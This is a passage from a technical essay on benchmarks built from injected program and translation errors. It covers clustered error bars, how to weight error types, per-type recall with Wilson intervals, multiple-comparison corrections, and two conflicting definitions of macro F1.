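Suppose system A is tested on four programs with five mutants each and detects 5, 5, 5 and 1 of them. Its recall is 80 percent, an average of four detections per program, and the differences from that average are 1, 1, 1 and −3. The standard error is √12/20, or 17 points, about twice the 9 points from the usual formula. Four programs are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the calculation is the same for 400. Another method is to resample whole seed examples at random, with all their mutants, and see how much the recall changes.

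Taking one mutant of each type from each seed example avoids clustering within a type, but mutants from the same seed still cluster in the overall score. In CRUXEval, an average of 2.6 of the five rules apply to each function that has any mutants, so taking one mutant for each applicable rule would give about 1,870 mutants from 711 functions. If an LLM misreads one function, its scores on several types can drop at once, so error bars for the overall score should also treat each function as a unit.

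Shared seed examples are an advantage when comparing two systems. Suppose system B detects 4, 4, 4 and 0 of the mutants in the same four programs. Its recall is 60 percent, and its standard error is also 17 points, so separate error bars for the two systems would overlap heavily. But A detects one more mutant than B in every program, so an evaluator who calculates A's lead program by program will find that it doesn't vary.

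## Which mix of error types a score should represent

Better sampling and correct error bars make the recall on each error type more trustworthy, but someone still has to decide how much each type should count in the overall score. An uneven mix of error types makes the score too high or too low if readers take it as a measure of general ability to find errors, the benchmark's mix differs from the mix that matters to those readers, and the system's average recall differs between the over-represented and under-represented types. Any of these conditions can fail, so unevenness alone doesn't show that a benchmark is biased, though people often treat it as if it does. Checking the second condition also requires choosing a target mix first.

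### What readers take the score to mean

Some benchmark builders don't claim to measure general ability. Ouyang, Yang and Zhang (2024) built MuBench, a benchmark for automatic program repair tools, by injecting 1,700 simple bugs into Java programs. They acknowledge that their seven mutation rules may not represent real bugs, so they use the results only to study each tool's characteristics, and an unrealistic mix of bugs does little harm for that purpose.

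Readers are more likely to treat a headline score as a forecast. Wang and colleagues trained a model, FormalRx-8B, to detect and diagnose wrong translations of mathematics into Lean. Their abstract reports an F1 of 0.88 for telling right translations from wrong ones, with no breakdown by error type. Anyone choosing a tool to check new translations would naturally read that number as a forecast of how well the model would do on them.

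The premise about recall usually holds too. The performance of repair tools varies by error type as sharply as that of the translation metrics and LLMs discussed earlier. Ouyang and colleagues tested 12 tools on 100 bugs from each rule, and counted a bug as fixed if the repaired program compiled to the same code as the original. PraPR, which applies repair templates to compiled code, fixed 76 bugs with a changed bitwise operator and 6 with a changed comparison. AlphaRepair, which uses an LLM, fixed 5 of the bitwise bugs and 74 of the comparison bugs.

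### Real errors are uneven too

Equal shares look like the obvious cure for an uneven benchmark. In *Mutations* (2014), Gopinath, Jensen and Groce object that using all mutation rules equally would misrepresent real faults. They sampled code changes from more than 5,000 open-source projects in C, Java, Python and Haskell, used a classifier to pick out the bug fixes, and compared these with common mutation rules. The table covers Java fixes that changed a single place, and only the changes that fit one of the rules:

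| Kind of change | Share of these fixes | Equal share |
|---|---|---|
| One variable replaced by another | 53% | 17% |
| Constant changed | 31% | 17% |
| Constant replaced by a variable, or the reverse | 11% | 17% |
| Negation added or removed | 3% | 17% |
| One added or subtracted | 1% | 17% |
| Two-operand operator replaced by another | 1% | 17% |

Giving each error type an equal share would put 51 percent of the weight on the wrong types. The mismatch is worse if each of MuBench's seven rules counts equally, because five of them replace one two-operand operator with another, the rarest change in the table. These shares are approximate because the classifier was right 79 percent of the time.

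In the four-rule example, equal shares can put systems A and B in the wrong order. Suppose that 60 percent of real errors are deleted statements, 30 percent are changed constants and 10 percent are changed comparisons, leaving locking errors aside. A would then detect 83.0 percent of real errors and B 77.5 percent. The benchmark's own uneven mix gives nearly the same scores, 84.7 and 77.5 percent. Equal shares give 65.0 and 75.0 percent, which understates A by 18 points and places it below B.

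So an uneven mix of error types is not, by itself, evidence of bias. But the objection doesn't justify whatever mix the filters leave. The uneven benchmark did well here only because its mix resembles the assumed real one, and no filter guarantees that resemblance.

### Natural frequency

The most obvious choice is the mix of errors that will occur when the system is in use. A score that weights each error type by its share of that mix estimates the fraction of real errors the system will catch, provided that it detects injected and real errors of the same type equally well.

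Brancas and colleagues based their tool LogMorph on students' mistakes to approximate a natural mix of error types. Most types were within 2 percentage points of their frequency among the students' errors, but cut errors fell from 6.93 percent among the students' errors to 1.30 percent among the synthetic ones. Wrong predicate names, where a program calls the wrong procedure, rose from 9.41 to 12.68 percent.

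These gaps would have a modest effect on most overall scores. If a judge found 30 percent of cut errors and 80 percent of everything else, its recall would be nearly 3 points higher on LogMorph's mix than on the students'. This would be a bigger problem for a teacher who wanted to know whether the judge could help with cuts, because the overall score would barely reflect the weakness.

The target is also uncertain. The 6.93 percent comes from 14 cut errors in a sample of 200 submissions, so the true share could plausibly be from about 4 to 11 percent. For a type with a share near 10 percent, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, so a match within 2 points is as good as this sample can support.

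A natural mix also depends on what counts as an error. In 59 of the 200 submissions, a whole predicate was missing. Brancas and colleagues deliberately excluded these because students often submitted unfinished programs to test the parts they had written. That makes sense for a tool that imitates mistakes, but a judge that assesses submissions as they arrive would receive many such programs, and missing predicates would be the largest single subtype.

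Even a set of real errors is a filtered sample. Brancas and colleagues found the students' bugs by looking for submissions that passed more tests than the same student's previous version, which leaves out bugs that the tests missed and bugs that students never fixed. Any mix based on bug fixes has this limitation, because it includes only errors that someone noticed. A new judge is most useful on errors that existing checks miss, but the frequencies of those errors are much harder to measure.

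VeriBugBench is further from its natural target. Meng and colleagues compared its mutants with 1,298 bug-fixing changes from 300 Verilog projects, the same collection that had inspired their mutation rules. They sorted the edits by the kind of statement affected:

| Statement affected | Real fixes | VeriBugBench |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | 29.20% | 44.69% |
| Declaration | 26.08% | 1.43% |
| If statement | 24.83% | 40.40% |
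| Process block | 9.78% | 6.08% |
| Case statement | 7.84% | 6.72% |

These are shares of edit records, not of the 2,608 mutants, because one mutant can produce several records. About 31 percent of the benchmark's records would have to move to another category to match the real fixes, most of them to declarations. Meng and colleagues attribute the differences to allowing only single-location changes that leave the code able to run. Changing a declaration often requires matching changes elsewhere, so such errors are probably hard to inject under that restriction.

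The same benchmark looks much closer to real fixes when its errors are sorted by the expression affected instead. Expressions that combine two values, such as a sum or a comparison, make up 43.64 percent of its records and 43.43 percent of the real ones. A claim that a benchmark has a realistic mix therefore means little without the classification used to measure it. Meng and colleagues claim only broad agreement, and they note that some projects appear in both collections.

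Error-type frequencies from one setting may not suit another. In Gopinath and colleagues' data, changed constants made up 14 percent of the changes in single-place bug fixes in Python but only 8 percent in Haskell. A Haskell benchmark that used the Python mix would overrepresent changed constants by almost a factor of two.

### Equal weight

Giving each error type equal weight is useful when nobody knows the natural frequencies, or when the aim is to find weaknesses. A developer who wants a judge that can detect every type of error may care as much about a rare type as a common one. The macro-average is the chance that the judge detects an error chosen by picking a type at random and then picking a random error of that type.

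The result depends on how the builder divides errors into types. In the four-rule example, B leads A by 10 points when the three types are deletions, constants and comparisons. If the builder splits deletions into deleted assignments, deleted function calls and deleted return statements, and each system detects all three equally well, there are five types and both systems score 77 percent. Splitting deletions into four types instead would put A ahead, 80.0 to 77.5 percent, even though neither system's answers have changed.

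A detailed classification can therefore act as a hidden weighting. In FormalRx, giving each type equal weight would make the 58 integration errors count as much in total as the 7,243 missing premises. The categories were designed to describe errors clearly, so they may not be equally important, though someone might still want to weight them equally. Benchmark builders who do so should at least settle the list of types before they see any system's results.

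### Weight by severity

Some errors do more damage than others. If type *k* makes up a share *f*ₖ of real errors and an average error of that type has severity *v*ₖ, the target share is

*q*ₖ = *f*ₖ × *v*ₖ / Σⱼ *f*ⱼ × *v*ⱼ

The score then estimates the share of total harm that comes from errors the system would catch. This formula still needs the natural frequencies, so anyone who weights by severity has to judge harm and also deal with the problems of measuring frequency.

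Machine translation has unusually good data for this. DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, analysed human annotations of English–German translations from a 2024 evaluation campaign. In general, an output lost 1 point for each minor error, 5 for each major error, and 25 if it wasn't a translation at all.

| Category | Errors | Average weight | Total weight | Share of total weight |
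|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 3,805 | 3.35 | 12,749 | 45% |
| Unnatural or awkward style | 1,996 | 1.81 | 3,620 | 13% |
| Grammar | 1,052 | 1.98 | 2,088 | 7% |
| Spelling | 658 | 1.49 | 978 | 3% |
| Not a translation | 39 | 25.00 | 975 | 3% |
| Punctuation | 1,884 | 0.14 | 262 | 1% |

Mistranslation has more total weight than any other category, mainly because it is so common. Six other categories, including omissions and wrong grammatical gender, have a higher average weight per error. Weighting errors by severity can change the mix considerably. Punctuation is the third most common category in the annotations but makes up less than 1 percent of the total weight, while 39 outputs that weren't translations have as much total weight as 658 spelling errors.

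The statistic that summarises the results can also favour frequent or severe errors without anyone choosing weights. DiIanni and Deutsch constructed an imaginary perfect detector for each of 23 error categories and checked how well its scores agreed with the full human scores. They measured agreement in two ways. Pairwise accuracy depends only on which of two translations is better or whether they tie, while their own measure, Pairwise Difference Pearson, also depends on how much better one translation is. The punctuation detector ranked third by pairwise accuracy but fifteenth by Pairwise Difference Pearson, and the detector for non-translations moved from sixteenth to second.

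DiIanni and Deutsch prefer their measure because it follows the weight of each error more closely. They acknowledge that it is sensitive to extreme values, and a 25-point error is extreme on this scale. Both properties probably contribute to the high rank of a detector that responds to only 39 errors.

For program bugs, severity depends even more on the setting. The same boundary error might be harmless in a game and dangerous in software that calculates drug doses. Suppose that in the four-rule example a missed deletion costs 1 unit, a missed constant error 2 and a missed comparison error 10. Using the same supposed natural frequencies as before, the three targets give:

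| Target mix | Deletion | Constant | Comparison | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural frequency | 60% | 30% | 10% | 83.0% | 77.5% |
| Equal weight | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Frequency times severity | 27.3% | 27.3% | 45.5% | 56.8% | 74.1% |

A will catch more errors, but B will prevent more damage. Someone who pays reviewers to fix every remaining bug might prefer A, while someone who fears one expensive failure should prefer B. The benchmark's builder can't choose between these aims on statistical grounds, so they have to state the target and why they chose it.

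### Whether reweighting makes injected errors stand for real ones

A perfect target mix would still correct only part of the difference between a benchmark score and performance on real errors. Let *p*ₖ be the benchmark share of type *k*, *q*ₖ its share of real errors, *r*ₖ the system's recall on injected errors of that type, and *r*′ₖ its recall on real ones. Then

benchmark score − real recall = Σₖ (*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ) × *r*ₖ + Σₖ *q*ₖ × (*r*ₖ − *r*′ₖ)

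The right weights remove the first sum but not the second, which depends on whether injected errors are as easy to detect as real errors of the same type. If no rule injects a type, *r*ₖ is unknown and the calculation can't be done.

Many real errors fall outside the usual types. Gopinath and colleagues found that a typical fault involves three to four tokens, the smallest units of code, such as a name or an operator. Traditional mutation rules mostly change one token. Even among bug fixes confined to a single place, the share that matched none of the rules ranged from 64 percent in C to 80 percent in Haskell.

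Mutants that don't look like real bugs can still rank test suites correctly if tests that catch them also tend to catch real bugs. Brancas and colleagues cite two studies that found significant correlations of this kind, but Gopinath and colleagues were unconvinced by the earlier one because its real faults came from a single program. An LLM judge may also be affected by how the code looks. Some LogMorph mutants check whether an empty list is less than a new variable, which Brancas and colleagues say no student would write. Such a mutant can be much easier to spot than a student's mistake, even if its category has exactly the right frequency.

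Injected errors can also be unrealistic because of where they are. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2021), Bundt, Fasano and colleagues tested eight fuzzers, programs that search for crashes by running software on huge numbers of generated inputs. In 733,000 hours of processor time, the fuzzers triggered 3,421 different bugs but found none of at least 50 publicly reported real bugs in the same programs.

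The zero is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of the real bugs were unlikely to show up without a memory checker, which was switched off, and 17 could occur only with command-line options that the experiment didn't use. Other fuzzers had already searched some of these programs for years, so the easiest real bugs were probably gone. In a later experiment, improved fuzzers occasionally found three of the four known bugs in one program.

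Still, the injected bugs were easier in ways that error types don't capture. The main injection tool, LAVA, places bugs along a path that the program takes on a known input. In the three programs with known real bugs, 172 of the 204 injected bugs were at most one step away from code that fuzzers usually reached within an hour. To reach two of the real bugs that could be detected without a memory checker, a fuzzer had to go through at least two functions outside that code.

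Many injected bugs also had an artificial trigger, a particular number that the input had to contain. The popular fuzzer AFL found 15 of 861 bugs by itself and 655 when Bundt and colleagues gave it a list of constants extracted from the program. Weighting memory errors differently from other errors would fix neither problem, because both problems occur among bugs of the same type.

Program repair offers a more detailed comparison, because Ouyang and colleagues also ran their 12 tools on 140 real single-line bugs from Defects4J, a standard collection of Java bugs. They told each tool where the bug was in both experiments. The table shows five of the tools, with the results for injected bugs added up over the seven rules:

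| Tool | Injected bugs fixed, of 700 | Real bugs fixed, of 140 | Real bugs fixed, manual check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfAPR | 441 (63%) | 35 (25%) | 40 |
| RewardRepair | 292 (42%) | 44 (31%) | 45 |
| AlphaRepair | 287 (41%) | 48 (34%) | 50 |
| Recoder | 285 (41%) | 38 (27%) | 40 |
| TBar | 125 (18%) | 36 (26%) | 40 |

The first two columns of results use the same automatic check, which accepts a repair only if it compiles to the same code as the correct program. The manual check also accepts correct repairs that compile differently.

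SelfAPR is far ahead on injected bugs but only fifth on real ones by the automatic count. Reweighting the seven rules can't explain why it falls below RewardRepair, because it fixed more bugs than RewardRepair from every rule. Its smallest lead was 84 to 79, on changed constants, so it would lead by at least 5 points under any mix of these rules. On the real bugs, it trails by 6 points, or by 4 after the manual check. Its exact rank is uncertain with only 140 real bugs, but it clearly doesn't have the large lead it had on injected ones.

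The likely reason is that SelfAPR was trained on more than a million artificial bugs, which were made from the projects under test and were much like those in MuBench. Injected bugs were a better guide for the other tools. The rank correlation between the two automatic counts, where 1 means the same order, is 0.78 for all 12 tools and 0.85 without SelfAPR. An injected benchmark can therefore give a useful rough ranking but still badly misplace a system trained on similar errors.

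FormalRx-8B shows the same pattern. Wang and colleagues trained it on injected errors, and its F1 fell from 0.881 on an injected test set to 0.596 on ConsistencyCheck and 0.502 on EPLA, two collections of naturally occurring errors. Part of this drop comes from the class ratio, since wrong translations make up about three quarters of the injected test set but only about a third of each natural set. A system that labeled every translation as wrong would have an F1 of about 0.86 on the injected set, 0.50 on ConsistencyCheck and 0.48 on EPLA.

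The published precision, recall and accuracy are enough to work out the false-positive rate, and from it the balanced accuracy, which doesn't depend on the class ratio:

| Test set | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy | GPT-5-mini's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalRx (injected) | 84% | 18% | 83% | 69% |
| ConsistencyCheck (natural) | 65% | 27% | 69% | 80% |
| EPLA (natural) | 49% | 21% | 64% | 66% |

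If FormalRx-8B had kept its recall and false-positive rate from the injected set, the different class ratio alone would have lowered its F1 to about 0.76 on ConsistencyCheck and 0.75 on EPLA. That accounts for roughly two fifths of the drop on ConsistencyCheck and a third of the drop on EPLA. The rest comes from lower recall and a higher false-positive rate. The ranking also changes, with FormalRx-8B beating GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose LLM, by 14 points on the injected errors but losing to it by 11 on ConsistencyCheck.

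Wang and colleagues warn that some of EPLA's labels are unreliable, so its results may exaggerate the decline. The natural sets also contain different mathematical problems, which may be harder for reasons unrelated to the errors. Neither set labels its errors by type, so nobody can reweight the injected results to match the natural mix, or tell how much of the lost recall comes from a different mix rather than from harder errors within each type.

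## Reporting results for each error type

A benchmark's builder can't choose a target mix that suits every reader, but readers can apply their own if the report gives recall for each error type. They also need the number of mutants behind each figure and an account of the mutants that are missing. This table reports the earlier four-rule example in that form, assuming that a compiler check and then a test-based filter rejected the missing mutants:

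| Error type | Generated | Rejected by compiler | Rejected by tests | Retained | A's recall (95% interval) | B's recall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 1,000 | 80 | 20 | 900 | 95% (93–96%) | 80% (77–82%) |
| Constant | 1,000 | 0 | 400 | 600 | 80% (77–83%) | 75% (71–78%) |
| Comparison | 1,000 | 0 | 900 | 100 | 20% (13–29%) | 70% (60–78%) |
| Locking | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | no data | no data |
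| Micro-average | 4,000 | 80 | 2,320 | 1,600 | 84.7% | 77.5% |
| Macro-average of three types | | | | | 65.0% | 75.0% |

On the 1,000 clean examples, A's false-positive rate is 20 percent (18–23%) and B's is 10 percent (8–12%).

The row for locking errors stays in the table although it has no results. Without it, a reader would assume that the macro-average covers every type the builder tried to include. Entering zero percent would also be wrong, because neither system had a locking error to detect.

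The rejection columns show which filter to improve when a type is small. For comparison errors, it is the tests.

Some benchmarks need more columns. If the builder tried only some of the opportunities, the table should give both the number available and the number tried, which would have filled the gap in VeriBugBench's published counts. If a later check relabels mutants, as in FormalRx, the table should show how many moved into and out of each type. The table could also give the number of seed examples behind each type and the false-positive rate on those examples.

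### EduPluginBench and DEMETR

*EduPluginBench* (Kadir, 2026) comes close to this format. It evaluates automatic checks on plugins for educational software, which may read course data or write grades. The benchmark has 120 correct plugins and 40 mutation rules, five for each of eight error types. Applying every rule to every plugin gives 4,800 combinations. The main experiment uses 1,440 of them, 12 per plugin, and the records list the other 3,360 as valid but unsampled.

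A mutant is valid only if it triggers a hidden check for its own error type and leaves the results of the other seven checks unchanged. Kadir records failed attempts in an audit table, including those where a rule didn't apply. The table is empty, so readers can tell that filtering did not affect the mix of error types and that the final counts of 170 to 191 mutants per type come from sampling alone. The lack of failures is partly due to the rules, which Kadir wrote to apply to any plugin in the benchmark's standard format. Rules for ordinary code would usually produce many more failures.

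EduPluginBench also shows why a balanced benchmark still needs results by type. Conventional checks, such as functional tests and security scans, detected 25.3 percent of the mutants, with a macro-average of 25.0 percent across the eight types. Neither figure is close to the detection rate for any single type, because the checks detected all 365 security and dependency mutants and none of the 1,075 others, which included privacy and accessibility errors.

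Adding checks based on each plugin's specification raised recall to 100 percent for every error type. Kadir warns that this shows only that the checks agree with the benchmark's rules, since both come from the same specifications.

In a separate experiment, two LLMs wrote 600 plugins, and none passed the first round of basic checks. This left no plugins for measuring the later checks, so Kadir reports the recall of those checks as undefined, explaining that a zero would look as if the checks had failed. The row for locking errors is empty for the same reason.

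Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) reported results for each error type in machine translation. In *DEMETR*, they altered English translations in 35 ways, with about 1,000 examples of most kinds, and measured how often each of 14 quality metrics scored the original above the altered version.

The metric COMET-QE scored the original translation above the altered one 85 percent of the time overall. But it did no better than chance when the altered version was a translation of a different sentence, and it scored translations higher without their final punctuation 88 percent of the time. Grouping the errors by severity would have hidden the punctuation problem, because missing punctuation counts as a minor error, and COMET-QE was most accurate on minor errors, at 90 percent.

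Karpinska and colleagues also measured how far each score fell, as a fraction of the drop caused by an empty translation. BERTScore, another metric, ranked the original higher in 98 percent of all pairs. Yet its drop for a wrong number was only 4 percent of its drop for an empty translation, compared with 33 percent for putting the sentence in lowercase. If a system gives scores instead of verdicts, a report should include the average drop for each error type. A test that compares two versions of one sentence counts even a very small drop as a detection, but that drop could easily be smaller than the ordinary differences in score between translations.

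### How much a small type can show

A recall of 100 percent could come from one mutant or from a thousand. The usual margin of error can't tell these apart, because it depends on *r*(1 − *r*)/*n*, which is zero whenever a system detects everything. The *Wilson interval*, used in the table above, avoids this problem. It contains every true recall that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error calculated from the true recall instead of the observed one. If a system detects all *n* mutants, a true recall of *r* belongs in the interval when

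1 − *r* ≤ 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*)

Squaring both sides and simplifying gives

*r* ≥ *n* / (*n* + 3.84)

The lower bound is therefore 21 percent for one mutant, 68 percent for eight and 99 percent for 285. To show that recall is at least 90 percent, a builder needs 35 mutants of a type even if the system detects every one. When a system detects none, the upper bound is 3.84/(*n* + 3.84). For example, Kadir ran a general-purpose scanner on 16 real vulnerabilities in the learning platform Moodle and it found none, so its true recall on such errors could be as high as 19 percent.

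The Wilson interval is an approximation and is too optimistic for the error types with the fewest mutants. If the results are independent, a system with recall *r* detects all *n* mutants of a type with probability *r*ⁿ. When a system detects all of them, a stricter method sets the lower bound at the recall for which this probability is 2.5 percent. That lower bound is 2.5 percent for one mutant and 63 percent for eight.

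Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Foundation Models for Variability-Induced Compilation Errors*, give a good example of how much this matters. They studied C programs with sections that the compiler includes only when certain options are switched on, so an error may break some configurations of a program but not others. They injected 95 compilation errors into files from five open-source projects, added five historical bugs, and asked the coding assistant Codex-GPT5.5 to find them. It found 94 of the 100. The table adds Wilson intervals to eight of their 12 groups:

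| Group | Detected | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer, member or array access | 16 of 19 | 84% | 62–94% |
| Function interface or call | 17 of 17 | 100% | 82–100% |
| Identifier or name | 15 of 15 | 100% | 80–100% |
| Delimiter or block structure | 11 of 12 | 92% | 65–99% |
| Declaration or type | 8 of 8 | 100% | 68–100% |
| Historical bugs | 4 of 5 | 80% | 38–96% |
| Return value or control transfer | 3 of 4 | 75% | 30–95% |
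| Preprocessor or feature condition | 1 of 1 | 100% | 21–100% |

Eight of the 11 mutation categories have a recall of 100 percent, but Gheyi and colleagues warn that several are too small for stable estimates. Errors that directly change a compile-time condition are the closest to the study's subject, but that category has only one mutant, so its confidence interval extends down to a recall of 21 percent. All the intervals may also be too narrow, because each project supplied 20 of the files and results from the same project may be related.

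Error types with very few examples also make the macro-average unstable. Here, the micro-average is 94.0 percent and the macro-average of the 12 groups is 94.2 percent. If Codex had missed the single preprocessor mutant, the micro-average would have fallen by one point and the macro-average by more than eight, to 85.9 percent.

### Looking at many types at once

The lowest recall in a long table will probably look like a weakness, even if the system detects every type equally well. Suppose a system's true recall is 90 percent on each of 12 types, and the benchmark has ten mutants of each type. The chance that at least one type will show a recall of 70 percent or less is 58 percent.

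The low recall on pointer errors could also be chance. A system with a true recall of 94 percent on every type would miss at least three of 19 mutants about one time in ten, and there were 12 groups in which this could have happened. Choosing the best results is just as misleading. The eight perfect categories together have 60 detections out of 60, which would give a lower bound of 94 percent on recall, but that bound isn't valid for categories selected because they had no misses.

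Comparing two systems type by type raises the same problem. If the systems are equally good on all *K* types, and the evaluator tests each difference at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95ᴷ

for independent tests. That is 46 percent for 12 types and 76 percent for FormalRx's 28.

*Holm's method* keeps this chance at or below 5 percent, even if the tests aren't independent. The evaluator sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05/*K*, the next with 0.05/(*K* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its limit. With three types and *p*-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, the limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three differences count as significant. Kadir applied this correction to two secondary comparisons. In the four-rule example, B's 50-point lead on comparison errors would remain significant under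 any reasonable correction.

Evaluators can also make small types less erratic by *partial pooling*, which pulls each type's recall toward the overall recall. If the system detects *d* of a type's *n* mutants and its overall recall is *R*, the adjusted estimate is

(*d* + *mR*) / (*n* + *m*)

where *m* controls the strength of the pull. It is as if each type had *m* extra mutants that the system detected at its overall rate. An *m* of 10 would suit a system whose true recall is about 94 percent on average and varies between types with a standard deviation of about 7 points. Evaluators normally estimate *m* from the spread of the results.

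With *m* at 10, estimated recall in the C study rises from 75 to 89 percent for return-value errors, but only from 84 to 88 percent for pointer errors. Pointer errors now have the lowest estimate, which makes sense because their low recall is based on 19 mutants, compared with four for return-value errors.

Pooling assumes that results on some error types help predict results on others. In EduPluginBench, the conventional checks found either all or none of each type's mutants, so the overall recall is a poor guide to any one type, and *m* should be close to zero. Pooling can also hide a real weakness on a rare type, so the table should keep the original counts. For a lost type, where *d* and *n* are both zero, the formula returns the overall recall, so printing the result in the locking row would present an assumption as a measurement.

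### Why precision doesn't divide by type

Every mutant has an error type, so recall is easy to calculate for each type. Clean examples have no error type, so if a judge answers only "right" or "wrong", its false alarms can't be matched to a type such as deletion or comparison. Calculating precision by type then requires an extra convention for how to count them.

One way to compute precision for each error type is to count every false alarm against every type. In the four-rule example, A makes 200 false alarms, so its precision would be 855/1,055, or 81 percent, on deletions and 20/220, or 9 percent, on comparisons. Much of that gap arises because fewer comparison mutants survived. If 900 had survived and A still detected 20 percent of them, its precision on comparisons would be 47 percent.

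An evaluator can remove this effect by assuming one clean example per mutant for every error type, which gives A a precision of 83 percent on deletions and 50 percent on comparisons. These figures add no information beyond recall and the false-positive rate, so reporting those two is simpler.

If a system has to name the error type, each false alarm can count against the type it names. This makes precision by type meaningful but changes the task, because the system can now detect an error and still give it the wrong label.

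Precision also depends on how common each type is, so it doesn't carry over to other settings as well as recall does. Opitz shows how to estimate precision in a new setting if recall on each type stays the same there. The estimate for each type is its recall times its expected share of the new data, divided by how often the system predicts that type there. There is no similar way to get the new recall from the old precision.

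Kadir reports precision only where the balance of clean and faulty examples is explicit, and does not treat it as a prediction of precision in real use. All 100 files in the C study contain a known error, so Gheyi and colleagues don't report precision for them. Codex listed 141 problems in those files, of which 94 matched the known errors. Nobody checked the other 47, so its precision could be anywhere from 67 to 100 percent.

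False alarms can still be usefully divided by the kind of clean example. In another experiment, Gheyi and colleagues gave the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B 5,000 short C programs, including 2,335 that compiled in every configuration. It wrongly flagged 10 percent of these. Almost all the false alarms came from 309 programs that produced a compiler warning but no error. The model flagged 70 percent of those and only 0.4 percent of the rest. A developer whose code rarely produces warnings would therefore see far fewer false alarms than the overall rate suggests.

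### Two formulas called macro F1

When a system names error types, papers often summarise the results as "macro F1". Opitz points out that this name covers two formulas. One calculates F1 for each type and takes the mean:

mean of F1 scores = (1/*K*) × Σₖ 2*P*ₖ*R*ₖ / (*P*ₖ + *R*ₖ)

Here *P*ₖ and *R*ₖ are the precision and recall for type *k*. The other formula averages precision and recall over the types first, then combines the averages *P̄* and *R̄*:

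F1 of the averages = 2*P̄R̄* / (*P̄* + *R̄*)

The mean of the F1 scores for each error type can differ by as much as 0.5 from the F1 calculated from average precision and average recall. Suppose a system has nearly perfect precision and almost no recall on one of two error types, and the reverse on the other. Both F1 scores are near zero, so their mean is too. But average precision and average recall are both about 0.5, so the F1 calculated from them is also about 0.5.

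Opitz examined 42 overview papers from SemEval, a series of language-processing contests, and found a formula for the chosen metric in only about a quarter. One team trained its system for one definition of macro F1 and learned too late that the organisers used the other.

The reported results for FormalRx-8B show why the formula matters. For naming the error type, Wang and colleagues give a precision of 0.905, a recall of 0.583 and a "macro F1" of 0.709. Since

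2 × 0.905 × 0.583 / (0.905 + 0.583) = 0.709

the score fits the F1 of the averages. A mean of 28 separate F1 scores would match only by coincidence.

However, the precision and recall themselves appear to be calculated over all translations together, not averaged over types. The test set has 5,251 wrong translations and 1,779 correct ones. If the recall of 0.583 covers all the wrong translations, the model named the right type for about 3,061 of them. Its separately reported detection results imply that it wrongly flagged about 320 correct translations. Dividing 3,061 by 3,061 + 320 gives 0.905, which matches the reported precision. The same calculation reproduces the precision of 0.814 reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

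The 0.709 is therefore probably a pooled score, in which common error types count more, and not a macro-average under either definition. The precision also seems to leave out about 1,330 other wrong translations that FormalRx-8B flagged without naming the right type. If these counted as false positives, the model's precision would be 0.65 and its F1 about 0.61. Calculating a macro F1 would require the precision and recall for each of the 28 types.

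### Overlapping types and the wish for one number

Many errors fit more than one category, so results by type can look arbitrary. Builders who inject errors can prevent some of this overlap. Kadir's validity rule excludes any mutant that triggers the check for a second error type. For errors that still fit several categories, Wang and colleagues use a fixed order of priority, and Gheyi and colleagues assign one main category.

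A mutant with several labels appears in several rows of the table, but the micro-average should still count it only once. *SketchJudge* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with 1,015 hand-drawn answers to school and textbook problems, comparing the set of error types that a model named for each answer with the correct set. The score is twice the number of types the two sets share, divided by the sum of the sets' sizes. If the correct set has two types and the model names only one of them, it scores 2/3.

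Su and colleagues averaged the score for naming error types only over wrong answers that the model had also judged wrong, so errors it missed did not lower the average. On the physics problems, Qianfan-VL-8B told right answers from wrong ones with 46 percent accuracy, which is below chance and the lowest of 16 models. It still had the third-highest score for naming error types, ahead of GPT-5. A score for naming types should therefore appear beside recall over all errors.

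The macro-average also depends on how the benchmark divides errors into types, as the earlier example of splitting deletions showed. In EduPluginBench, the conventional checks have a macro-average of 25 percent because they catch two of the eight types. If the benchmark combined the other six into a single "policy" type, the same checks would catch two of three types and score 67 percent. A builder can publish the result for every mutant so that readers can group the mutants differently.

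A single score lets readers rank systems, but it can hide differences that would change which one they choose. Opitz gives an example from a 2017 contest in which systems labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Two systems tied for first place by macro-averaged recall, and one of them had a recall of 88 percent on one class and 51 percent on another. The fifth-place system's recall stayed between 64 and 70 percent on all three classes, and it had the highest accuracy. Opitz suggests naming several winners when there is no strong case for a single metric.

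A headline with room for only one score can still state how the error types are weighted and which types were not tested. In the four-rule example, it could say that B detects 75 percent of errors when deletions, constants and comparisons count equally, and that locking errors were not tested. A buyer who worries about locking errors would then know to test for them separately.

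## Correcting the mix by sampling and by weighting

A builder whose results table shows an uneven mix of error types can delete mutants of the common types, make more of the rare ones, or weight the results. A type with no survivors needs a new rule or a new filter. The builder in the four-rule example might want every type to count equally, but the filters kept 900 deletions, 600 changed constants, 100 changed comparisons and no locking errors.

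### Cutting, filling quotas and weighting

The easiest remedy is to cut every type to the size of the smallest. The builder keeps 100 random mutants each of deletions, constants and comparisons, for a total of 300 out of 1,600. The share of mutants detected then weights each type equally, and running an LLM on 300 mutants takes little compute, but the builder throws away 1,300 valid mutants. This method also has to ignore lost types such as locking, which has no mutants, because cutting every type to that size would leave nothing.

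A quota sets the number of retained mutants for each type, and the builder generates candidates until every type reaches it. If the quota is *Q* and a fraction *s*ₖ of type *k*'s candidates survive, type *k* needs about *Q*/*s*ₖ candidates. A quota of 300 requires about 333 deletion candidates, 500 constant candidates and 3,000 comparison candidates. Each of the 1,000 seed examples has produced only one comparison candidate, so the builder would need two more places to inject a comparison error in every program, or many new programs.

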